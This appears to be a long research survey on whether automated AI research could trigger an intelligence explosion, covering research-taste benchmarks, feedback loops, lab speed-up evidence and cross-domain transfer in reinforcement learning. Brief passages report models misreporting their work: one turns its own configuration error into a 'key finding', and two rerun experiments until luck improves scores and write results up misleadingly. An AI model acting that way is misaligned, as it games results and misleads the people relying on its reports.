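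This uniform failure is partly due to the choice of tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Many of the remaining tasks are also not strictly AI research. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic, for example, and a model could make that mistake even if it were superb at running experiments.

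The two tests also differ in what they grade. *TasteVal* measures how quickly a model reaches an expert's score, while Epoch judges whether finished work is acceptable. A model that does four fifths of a job in an hour is very efficient, but someone still has to find and fix the rest.

The most important difference is probably feedback. In *TasteVal*, the model sees a score for each submission before it plans the next experiment, so it can soon tell when an idea is bad. Epoch's models had to notice their own mistakes. In a pilot experiment, one of them, GPT-6 Astra, gave the models it was studying too few tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

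Jaffe and Sherburn removed the feedback from four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when the model couldn't see the scores or the scoring method. Four tasks are too few for statistical significance, and the human experts didn't attempt this harder version, so 0.54 understates how well the model would compare with them on it. Still, we would expect this drop if models depend heavily on a clear score.

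Models are also bad at telling real gains from luck. In the *TasteVal* transcripts, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The same weakness appeared in a test of invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to develop a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gains, or 35% on a generous count, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its results, so the idea was hard to implement as well as to invent.

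*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The researchers behind the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Among other failings, the agents had a poor sense of what was worth publishing and were slow to abandon approaches that weren't working.

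That study and *TasteVal* agree better than their headlines suggest. *TasteVal* gives models the research problem, and its tasks rarely call for invention. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the result may reflect what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip more than a lack of originality in models.

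AI does less well on tests of choosing which problem to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with them 77% of the time.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a brilliant proposal that no human researcher had thought of would also score badly.

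Current models are therefore better than experts at some parts of AI research and worse at others. This unevenness partly supports premise 1, since research skills do not all arrive together with every other skill. But the skills where models lag, such as judging unfinished work and choosing what to study, are the ones Erdil and Barnett expected to come late. Those skills are also useful in many other jobs.

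### Three loops and where physical work enters

Premise 2 requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops that could cause this. They measure each loop's room for improvement in tenfold increases of "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

| Loop | What AI improves | Where physical work enters | Delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates alone | Tenfold gains available |
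|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and post-training | Only in running chips that already exist | About 3 months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | Hardware experiments, refitting factories and making the new chips | Many months | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Mining, transport, construction and factory work, all by robots | Years | 80% | 5 with energy captured on Earth |

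Forethought describes these numbers as very rough, and the probabilities don't account for regulation or conflict. The order of the loops is easier to defend. Software comes first because it is entirely virtual and has the shortest delays, while chip production comes last because it needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow.

The chip technology loop falls in between. An AI could do the design work on a computer, but someone has to test the designs on real hardware. Human technicians can do that, so this loop needs physical work but not robots. Only the chip production loop requires the AI to have solved robotics.

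The software loop could therefore improve an AI a great deal without any robots, as premise 2 supposes. But the argument has a problem if that loop is too weak. In one of Forethought's scenarios, progress accelerates only once all three loops are running. Capable robots would then have to come before the explosion, so we could not count on the explosion to provide them. In another scenario, the software loop quickly produces about three tenfold gains and then slows down. Whether an AI could build good robots at that point would depend on how much robotics research it had already done.

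### When software progress accelerates

In Lifland's account of the software loop, which he discusses with AXRP, whether progress accelerates depends on two quantities, M and β (beta). M is the factor by which research effort grows when software becomes ten times as efficient. β is the factor by which the research stock, meaning all the research effort so far, must grow to produce another tenfold gain. Each tenfold gain therefore takes β times as much work as the one before. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β, because research effort then grows faster than the work required.

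Suppose that β is 7, that the first tenfold gain takes 12 months, and that M is 10. The second gain takes 7 times as much work, but the company now has 10 times the research effort, so it needs

12 × 7/10 = 8.4 months

The third gain takes 5.9 months and the fourth 4.1. If this went on forever, the total time would approach 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. In practice, the time needed to train new models and the physical limits on efficiency would end the process much sooner.

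Now suppose that M is 5 and everything else is the same. The second gain takes 12 × 7/5 = 16.8 months, and the third 23.5. The AI may still be making faster progress than people could alone, but each gain takes 40% longer than the last, and there is no explosion. (Both cases treat research effort as constant within each step, which changes the lengths but not the ratio between them.)

The value of 7 is close to what Forethought's figures imply. Forethought cites an estimate that every doubling of cognitive input to AI research produces 1.2 doublings of software output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, a tenfold gain in output requires an increase in input of

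β = 10^(1/1.2) ≈ 6.8

If software that is ten times as efficient provides ten times the cognitive input, M is 10 and progress accelerates. But at the low end of the range, β is above 300, which is too high for any plausible M to produce acceleration. At the high end, β is only about 1.9. Because the range is so wide, the odds of acceleration seem about even.

### Experiments need computing power

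M might be well below 10, because research effort includes experiments as well as thought. Suppose a company's software improves so much that it can run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each researcher then gets a tenth as much computing time for experiments. Erdil and Barnett make a version of this objection, arguing that better algorithms can only very imperfectly make up for a shortage of data or computing power, because algorithms work together with both.

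One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and the compute multiplier in *TasteVal* measures this. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the model's probability that improving research taste can sustain an explosion by itself rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it rests on a large assumption. In their tasks, experiments run one at a time on a single chip and are scored quickly and reliably. Research at a leading company uses many more chips in parallel, and some of its questions come up only in very large models.

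A model might also make up for scarce experiments by thinking more between them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. It also cost 53% more to run.

Predicting results would save even more computing time, because researchers could skip experiments whose outcomes are already clear. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed half the gap in accuracy between simply guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best prediction that random variation allows. At the present rate, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, which is too late to help much if the explosion is over before then.

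In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Yet he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which use compute that isn't counted in the final training run, and an AI doing this research would need those experiments too.

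So the shortage of computing power is a strong objection to speed-ups in the hundreds or thousands, such as the later multipliers in *Takeoff Forecast*, but a weak one to a twofold or threefold speed-up, because choosing better experiments might achieve that on the same chips.

### Measured speed-ups

Companies hold most of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up their research, and Toner and colleagues note that the companies release it voluntarily and patchily. To support premise 2, the evidence would have to show that progress keeps getting faster. A one-time doubling in speed would mean that AI had helped a great deal, but it would leave premise 2 unproven.

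The cleanest measurement covers a single task and comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows how much a newer model helps compared with an older one on coding work with a clear target, but not how much it speeds up a whole company.

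Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's investigation at Anthropic that the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

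The condition in that sentence is premise 2, but there is another explanation for the speed-up that does not involve it. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on an index of benchmark scores also roughly doubled in speed, in 2024. The cause then seems to have been large-scale reinforcement learning that taught models to reason, since AI agents were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, so it may have gained the same benefit later. A compounding process should eventually produce a second doubling, which neither company had seen.

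OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws would have suggested that the decline would slow.

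The timing of this progress also fits a more ordinary explanation than the work of AI researchers. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the product of two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human ideas all at once, and then used computing power it had not been able to use well before. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog runs out. Another year of equally fast progress would be much harder to explain this way.

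Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A company could therefore speed up its research a great deal with no visible change in pretraining loss, or cut the loss quickly while other parts of its research continued at the same pace.

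Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI has contributed to its progress. According to Decrypt, it reported in October 2026 that AI had brought no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. At the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard. In October, about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

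## Training experiments that test transfer between domains

If training in AI research also made a model better at handling cloth, with no further work, transfer alone would be enough for premise 3. Most experiments on transfer use mathematics, code and puzzles because a program can check the answers. AI research involves a lot of coding and some mathematics, so the results are a reasonable guide to how far the benefits of research training might spread on their own.

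### How researchers measure transfer

Researchers test a model on domain B, train it on domain A only, and test it on B again. To compare several choices of A fairly, they start from the same model each time and use the same training method and number of examples.

A higher score on B still doesn't show what the training changed. Suppose three models train on mathematics, and each takes a test of 100 logic puzzles before and after. In the made-up numbers below, all three models' ordinary scores rise from 20 to 50.

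| What the training changed | First attempt, strict grading | First attempt, lenient grading | Solved at least once in 64 attempts, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It taught a new skill | 20 → 50 | 20 → 50 | 40 → 70 |
| It released a latent skill | 20 → 50 | 20 → 50 | 70 → 70 |
| It improved the formatting | 20 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 70 → 70 |

Strict grading accepts a correct answer only in the required format, such as inside a box, and lenient grading accepts it in any format. Before training, the model in the bottom row could already solve 50 puzzles on the first attempt, but it gave 30 of the answers in the wrong format. The model in the middle row could already solve 70 puzzles if it had enough attempts, and training made it more likely to find the right approach on the first one. Only the model in the top row can now solve puzzles that it could not solve before training.

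The last column is a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A puzzle that the model solves 5% of the time has a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts. If the model solves it once in a thousand attempts, the chance is only 6%, so a skill that appears new may have already existed but been very rare. The measure is also nearly useless for multiple-choice questions, because 64 random guesses will almost always include the right answer.

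Pass@k can suggest that a skill was latent, but it can't show how the model got it. The skill probably came from pretraining, and developers seldom publish all of a model's pretraining data, even when anyone can download the model. Researchers usually have to guess how many logic puzzles the data included, unless they pretrain a model themselves.

### Mathematics gains from almost anything, logic from very little

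Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each run used 3,000 examples from one of six domains. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training examples came from other domains. Scores in logic, simulation (predicting what a program will output without running it) and questions about tables barely rose unless the examples came from the same domain. Training on other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests much more than on hard competition problems.

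*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with 5,000 examples per domain. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
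| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for logic.

Some of these gains probably come from formatting. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would give 25%, yet the model started at about 10%. It must often have failed to give an answer that the grading program could read. The mathematics column looks doubtful for a similar reason. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the same untrained model scored 71.6% on the same mathematics test, MATH500. In the runs behind the table, it scored around 40% before training and no more than 66.3% after. Differences in prompts or permitted answer length could easily produce such a gap, and a model can learn to cope with those from any kind of training.

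The logic results are harder to explain by better formatting. Logic training raised the model's score on the logic test from 21% to 98%, whereas mathematics training raised it only to 30%. If formatting had been the main problem, mathematics training should have raised the score more.

Yin and colleagues also found evidence that reasoning itself can transfer. They trained the model on 5,000 prompts and classified its mistakes on MATH500. Before training, it reasoned wrongly on 26.6% of the problems and misformatted a correct answer on 1.8%. After training on mathematics, web questions or ordinary chat, reasoning errors fell to between 19.6% and 21.6%. Chat training raised mathematics accuracy to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% for mathematics training, even though it used no reference answers, only scores from a network that predicts human preferences. Mathematics training also raised accuracy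 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming.

Transfer to open-ended work was much weaker. On a benchmark that compares chat answers, the model's win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% with mathematics training and to 61.2% with chat training. This is a reason for caution about premise 3, because much work outside AI research, like the chat benchmark, has no single correct answer.

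*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest transfer between different kinds of problem. The researchers wrote programs that generate unlimited practice problems for more than 100 tasks, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the algorithmic ones, such as carrying out a procedure step by step. The model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. The paper gives these gains as 29.1% and 22.3%, but those are percentage points. In relative terms, algebra accuracy more than doubled and geometry accuracy rose 28-fold from almost nothing.

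Training included a small reward for correct formatting, so these figures may have the same weakness as the others, even though the final tests counted only accuracy. Training on algebra or on games lowered scores by about two points on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles that the model received as text.

### When training in one domain harms another

Training a model on mathematics sometimes makes it worse at coding. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its average score on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%, while its average on two puzzle tests rose from 9.1% to 24.1%.

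Both averages are misleading. The score on one coding test, HumanEval, rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while the score on the other, MBPP, fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. A general loss of coding skill should have lowered both. Most of the puzzle gain came from a test on which the base model scored 0.3%. A version already fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5% on that test with no further training, so the base model's low score was probably due to unusable answers rather than an inability to reason about puzzles.

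Training on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, lowered the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%, but the instruction-tuned model lost only three points. Code training lowered the base model's MATH500 score and raised the instruction-tuned model's. Li and colleagues traced part of the base model's loss to rigid answer formats it had learned from code. Narrow training seems to do less damage to a model that has already learned to respond well across a range of tasks.

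Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked for the same effect in models that other developers had released. They compared 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks that included law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points inside the training domains and fell by 3.2 points outside them. But the changes outside the training domains ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 28, and the models' developers had used different methods and data.

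Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. No copy made a statistically significant overall gain outside its own domain, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse outside theirs. Mathematics training did help with code. When they repeated the mathematics training with a model from Meta's Llama family, its score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so the losses do not occur in every model.

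To explain which domains help each other, they measured how differently people's questions in each domain make a model reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1,470 tasks, and a second model labelled each step of the solutions as, for example, planning, calculating or checking. For two domains in which steps of kind i make up shares pᵢ and qᵢ, the Jeffreys divergence is

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The measure of difference between two mixtures is zero when they are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive subjects, and 0.69 between code and those subjects. This fits the finding that mathematics helped code and that code training lowered the overall score in knowledge-intensive subjects. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it does not capture the finding that training on knowledge-intensive subjects improved performance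 in mathematics, while training on mathematics worsened performance in knowledge-intensive subjects.

The order of training also matters. Yang and colleagues reached 83% in mathematics and 41% in science by training on mathematics first. With science first, they reached 78% and 25%. Science training alone had given 38% in science, so the later mathematics training lowered that score by about a third. Training on mathematics, science and logic together avoided this loss and gave 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic. Cheng and colleagues also found that mixed training did as well as training on each domain separately, or better. A company can therefore prevent much of the harm if it has training tasks for every skill it wants to keep, but by definition it has none for an untrained domain.

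### Whether the skill was already there

The leading explanation for these patterns is that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. The web has a lot of mathematics, code and science, so a model may know more about them than its first answers show, and many kinds of practice can draw that knowledge out. Formal logic puzzles are rarer, so the model has less knowledge of them to draw out. Cheng et al. and Yang et al. both favor this explanation, but neither group could check it against their models' full pretraining data.

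In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the pretraining data by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. The same calculation could appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included one kind of story at every level of difficulty, from 2 to 20 arithmetic operations. It included the other kind only in two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how many. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems, half of each kind.

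When the rarer story made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models did not transfer their skill to it. At 1%, they learned to solve even its 20-operation problems. The reinforcement learning included 100,000 problems of the rarer kind in every case, so practice did not make up for the missing pretraining. This experiment is the best evidence for the pretraining explanation, since Zhang and colleagues changed the pretraining data and held the later training fixed. It is also fairly encouraging for an AI that lacks a skill, because 1% was enough, though 1% of 10 billion tokens is still roughly 100 million tokens about one kind of story.

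Researchers disagree more about whether reinforcement learning ever adds abilities that the base model lacked. In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts, which suggests that training only makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a clear example with 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

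There is also a theoretical argument for the same view. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the reasoning that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what the base model could already do, because it cannot start from attempts that all fail. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments in which random or even wrong rewards raised scores, mainly in Qwen models. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so it must already have had the knowledge.

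The theoretical argument is weaker than it appears because the model changes during training. After learning to solve moderately difficult problems, it may start to solve harder ones that it couldn't before. Zhang and colleagues observed this when they pretrained a model on problems of up to 10 operations, then trained it on problems of 11 to 14, which it could occasionally solve. Afterwards it did better than the pretrained version on problems of 15 to 20 operations, even when both had 128 attempts. Training on problems it had already mastered made it more reliable but gave it no new abilities.

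Developers can also help a model that succeeds too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guides the model on a few problems just beyond its reach until some attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning then takes over. This method improved results at 256 attempts per problem more consistently than ordinary training did, but it requires a teacher who can already do the task.

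Cheng and colleagues' results differ by task in a way that fits this. On competition mathematics, their trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its advantage over the base model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. It kept its advantage on a type of logic puzzle that is probably rare in pretraining data. The 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage on both tasks. These results also depend on how much randomness the researchers allow in the model's answers, so a single comparison at a large number of attempts should not be treated as conclusive.

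Reinforcement learning seems able to add abilities, but mostly in the domain where the model practises and just beyond what it can already do. When a model improves a lot in a domain it has not practised, the gains look more like skill it already had but wasn't using. For laundry, the model would probably only make better use of what it has read about folding.

### Agents, tools and images

Research requires a model to act, observe the result and act again, so tests with one question and one answer represent it poorly. Lifland's case for transfer also rests on agency skills, which answering questions hardly uses. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied agents in four text-based simulated worlds: an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one world at a time and tested it in the others.

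Success in the training world rose by 20 to 61 points, but 16 of the 18 scores in other worlds fell. The household training is the most relevant to robots, since the model learned to carry out commands such as opening a fridge and taking an apple. After that training, success in the laboratory, where many of the tasks are similar, fell from 18% to 10%. Training on the abstract box puzzle lowered it only to 13%.

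Liu and colleagues think that training in a world preserves a model's other skills better when that world contains more information and requires longer plans. That gives Lifland some support, though with only four worlds the pattern could be due to chance. They tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training. This raised success in the other worlds by between 6% and 43% in relative terms, but often did not restore it to its level before training. Having the model reason step by step also helped preserve its skills.

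Liu and colleagues' attempt to train a model in the laboratory also shows how much prior knowledge matters. The original model almost never succeeded there, and its success rate stayed close to zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. It began to learn only after they fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model never did, and failed one that the base model had solved. It solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after training, so search training did not transfer to mathematics.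 After training, it solved three mathematics problems that it had failed before and failed three that it had solved, which suggests that a change of a few questions could be luck.

Habits of using tools may transfer better than knowledge does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics alone, but let them write and run code while solving problems. The average score on three broader tests, covering subjects such as physics, biology and business, rose from 44.7% to 53.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 51.8% to 62.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Letting the smaller model run code without training had lowered its average to 38.7%, so it had to learn to use code well. AI research would give a model constant practice at this, and testing ideas with quick programs would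 be useful in most technical fields.

Agents also generalize better when they train in more varied settings. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* covers training in a single world, whereas *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the benefits of adding environments, tasks and attempts. Adding environments had the steepest returns in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Training across many harnesses instead of one raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score by about five points on combinations of features that were absent from its training. Each feature had appeared in training, so the novelty was modest. Still, AI research involves many tools and kinds of task, so training on it might do less harm to other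 skills than training in one simulated shop.

Tasks that use images require an agent to see as well as reason. In *Gym-V* (2026), agents play puzzles and games from pictures, with or without a caption describing the scene. On a task about finding the longest path, an agent with only the picture made little progress, while one with a caption soon played almost perfectly. The agent could do the reasoning once it had a description of the picture. A robot folding a shirt has no such caption, and it would not learn to locate the sleeve from more practice at reasoning.

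Training on one set of visual problems can improve performance on others. Alam (2026), in *Trace*, trained two vision-language models on 64,000 generated visual problems and raised their average scores on 24 outside benchmarks by 3.5 and 4.1 points. Developers can also move the effects of training from one network to another. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds part of the weight changes from a donor model's reinforcement learning to a vision-language model, which improves its visual reasoning with no further training. But someone has to choose which changes to add, so this is closer to building a skill into the model than to a skill carrying over from training in another domain. None of these experiments tests physical prediction, such as how a sleeve will fall when a gripper lets go.

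### From small models to frontier ones

Small open models are useful for finding causes because researchers can change one part of the training, train again and compare the results. With a model as small as Zhang and colleagues', they can even repeat the pretraining. Nobody outside a leading company can run such experiments on a frontier model, so when one does well in an unfamiliar field, outsiders usually can't tell whether the skill transferred or the company trained the model in that field.

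The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Each of Yin and colleagues' training runs used about 61,000 attempts, roughly 1% of the 5.3 million that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, a version of R1 that was not fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. Longer training could build more general habits or make a model more specialized. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between gains in mathematics and gains in other domains widened during training and then levelled off.

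The evidence on model size is also mixed. Cheng and colleagues' larger model gained more from training when both versions had many attempts, but this result was for domains it had trained on. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from four families and found no clear improvement in transfer. Some of those pairs also had different base models, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about frontier systems.

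Most of the studies also use Qwen models, which may respond unusually well to mathematical training. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on the same generated mathematics tasks, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on an outside mathematics benchmark and the Llama model gained 1.1.

A frontier model starts with far broader pretraining, so it has more latent skill for training on AI research to bring out, at least in fields that people have written about. These experiments don't show whether that skill includes anything useful for moving a gripper, because none of them trained a model on AI research or tested one on controlling a robot.

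## How far frontier models generalise beyond their training

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt described two ways a model might have a superhuman skill, using the example of writing very fast kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The skill might be attached, as if a narrow, weak AI were connected to the model as a tool. The model could then write superb kernels while using little of its other knowledge. Or the skill might be integrated, so that the model writes fast kernels by combining general ability, facts about chips and strategies that also work elsewhere. With a little practice, such a model could apply what it had learned to a very different field.

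A fast kernel keeps data close to the processor because moving data takes time. Someone who understood this principle might see that a warehouse should keep its most popular goods near the packing tables. A model that had only an attached skill in writing kernels would have to learn about warehouses separately.

Greenblatt's description suggests a test in which a weak model is trained to write kernels as well as the strong one does. If it succeeds but stays weak at everything else, the skill was attached. If the skill was integrated, the weak model will either write worse kernels or become broadly capable in training. A second test would give two copies of a model, only one of them trained on kernels, a little practice at planning warehouses. If the kernel-trained copy learned faster, some of its skill carried over. In practice, only the company that built the model could run this second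 test.

Greenblatt thought that the skills of frontier models in 2025 were much closer to attached than integrated, especially heavily practised skills such as competitive programming. He expected skills to become more integrated as models improved, and to be mostly integrated by the time AI could do virtually all cognitive work. Even then, he thought, models would probably be somewhat worse than people at integrating what they learn, but would make up for it with speed, vast knowledge and the ability to be trained once and run as many copies.

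Programming skill could be useful in many fields even if learning it doesn't improve a model's other abilities. One reader pointed out that models already tend to write a small program when a question calls for one. A superhuman programmer could therefore do superhuman work wherever a program can do the job. This helps less with laundry, because hand-written programs for folding cloth work badly, and a better programmer would still have to find out how the cloth behaves.

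### The dispute over o3 and photo geolocation

Another reader asked why Greenblatt expected skills to become more integrated. Greenblatt had linked to a paper on models that can describe their own learned behavior, but it tested only GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it couldn't show a trend. He replied that he relied mostly on a general sense of how well newer models do on tasks outside their training, and mentioned OpenAI's o3. The reader doubted that anyone outside OpenAI could know which tasks were outside o3's training.

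The best candidate for a skill o3 had without being trained on it was GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where in the world a photograph was taken. o3 was very good at this, and it seemed an odd thing for OpenAI to have taught it. But the computer scientist Daniel Kang, quoted at the time by the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought OpenAI probably had. His rule of thumb was that if you can think of a task with an easily checked answer, o3 has probably trained on it. Geolocation fits, since many online photographs carry the coordinates of where they were taken. A developer could hide the coordinates, ask the model for the location and reward it for a close guess.

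The reader who raised the example thought Kang's rule was overstated, because GeoGuessr is fairly obscure and building a training task takes much longer than thinking of one. He also cited the DeepGuessr benchmark, on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as models that OpenAI trained to reason at length.

The small gap between o3 and GPT-4o on DeepGuessr suggests that most of their geolocation skill came from pretraining, since the web has many photographs with place names beside them. If o3 had become good at geolocation by practising reasoning in other domains, it should have been far ahead of GPT-4o, which had much less of that practice. But the result doesn't prove that the skill came from pretraining, because OpenAI could have included geolocation tasks in the training of all these models.

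An impressive result on an unusual task has at least three possible explanations: the company trained the model on the task, the model learned it in pretraining, or the skill transferred from other training. The model's answers may look the same in each case. Companies rarely publish their training tasks, so outsiders may mistake a task the model was trained on for an untrained one.

Popular benchmarks are even less reliable for this purpose. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) argues that AI companies treat well-known tests as training goals. They pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. Models at first scored about 0% to 5% on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two very hard tests. Models that could have trained on data in the same format soon scored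 above 20%.

Games and puzzles that researchers design to be new also have this problem. A model's first score on such a puzzle may measure generalization, but once the puzzle is public, a company can produce thousands of similar ones to train on. Later scores then reflect both practice and generalization.

### Mathematics as evidence of breadth

Open problems in mathematics avoid part of this difficulty, because a model can't have seen a solution that nobody had found. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers solve 63% of the problems in full and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made substantial progress on roughly one in eleven.

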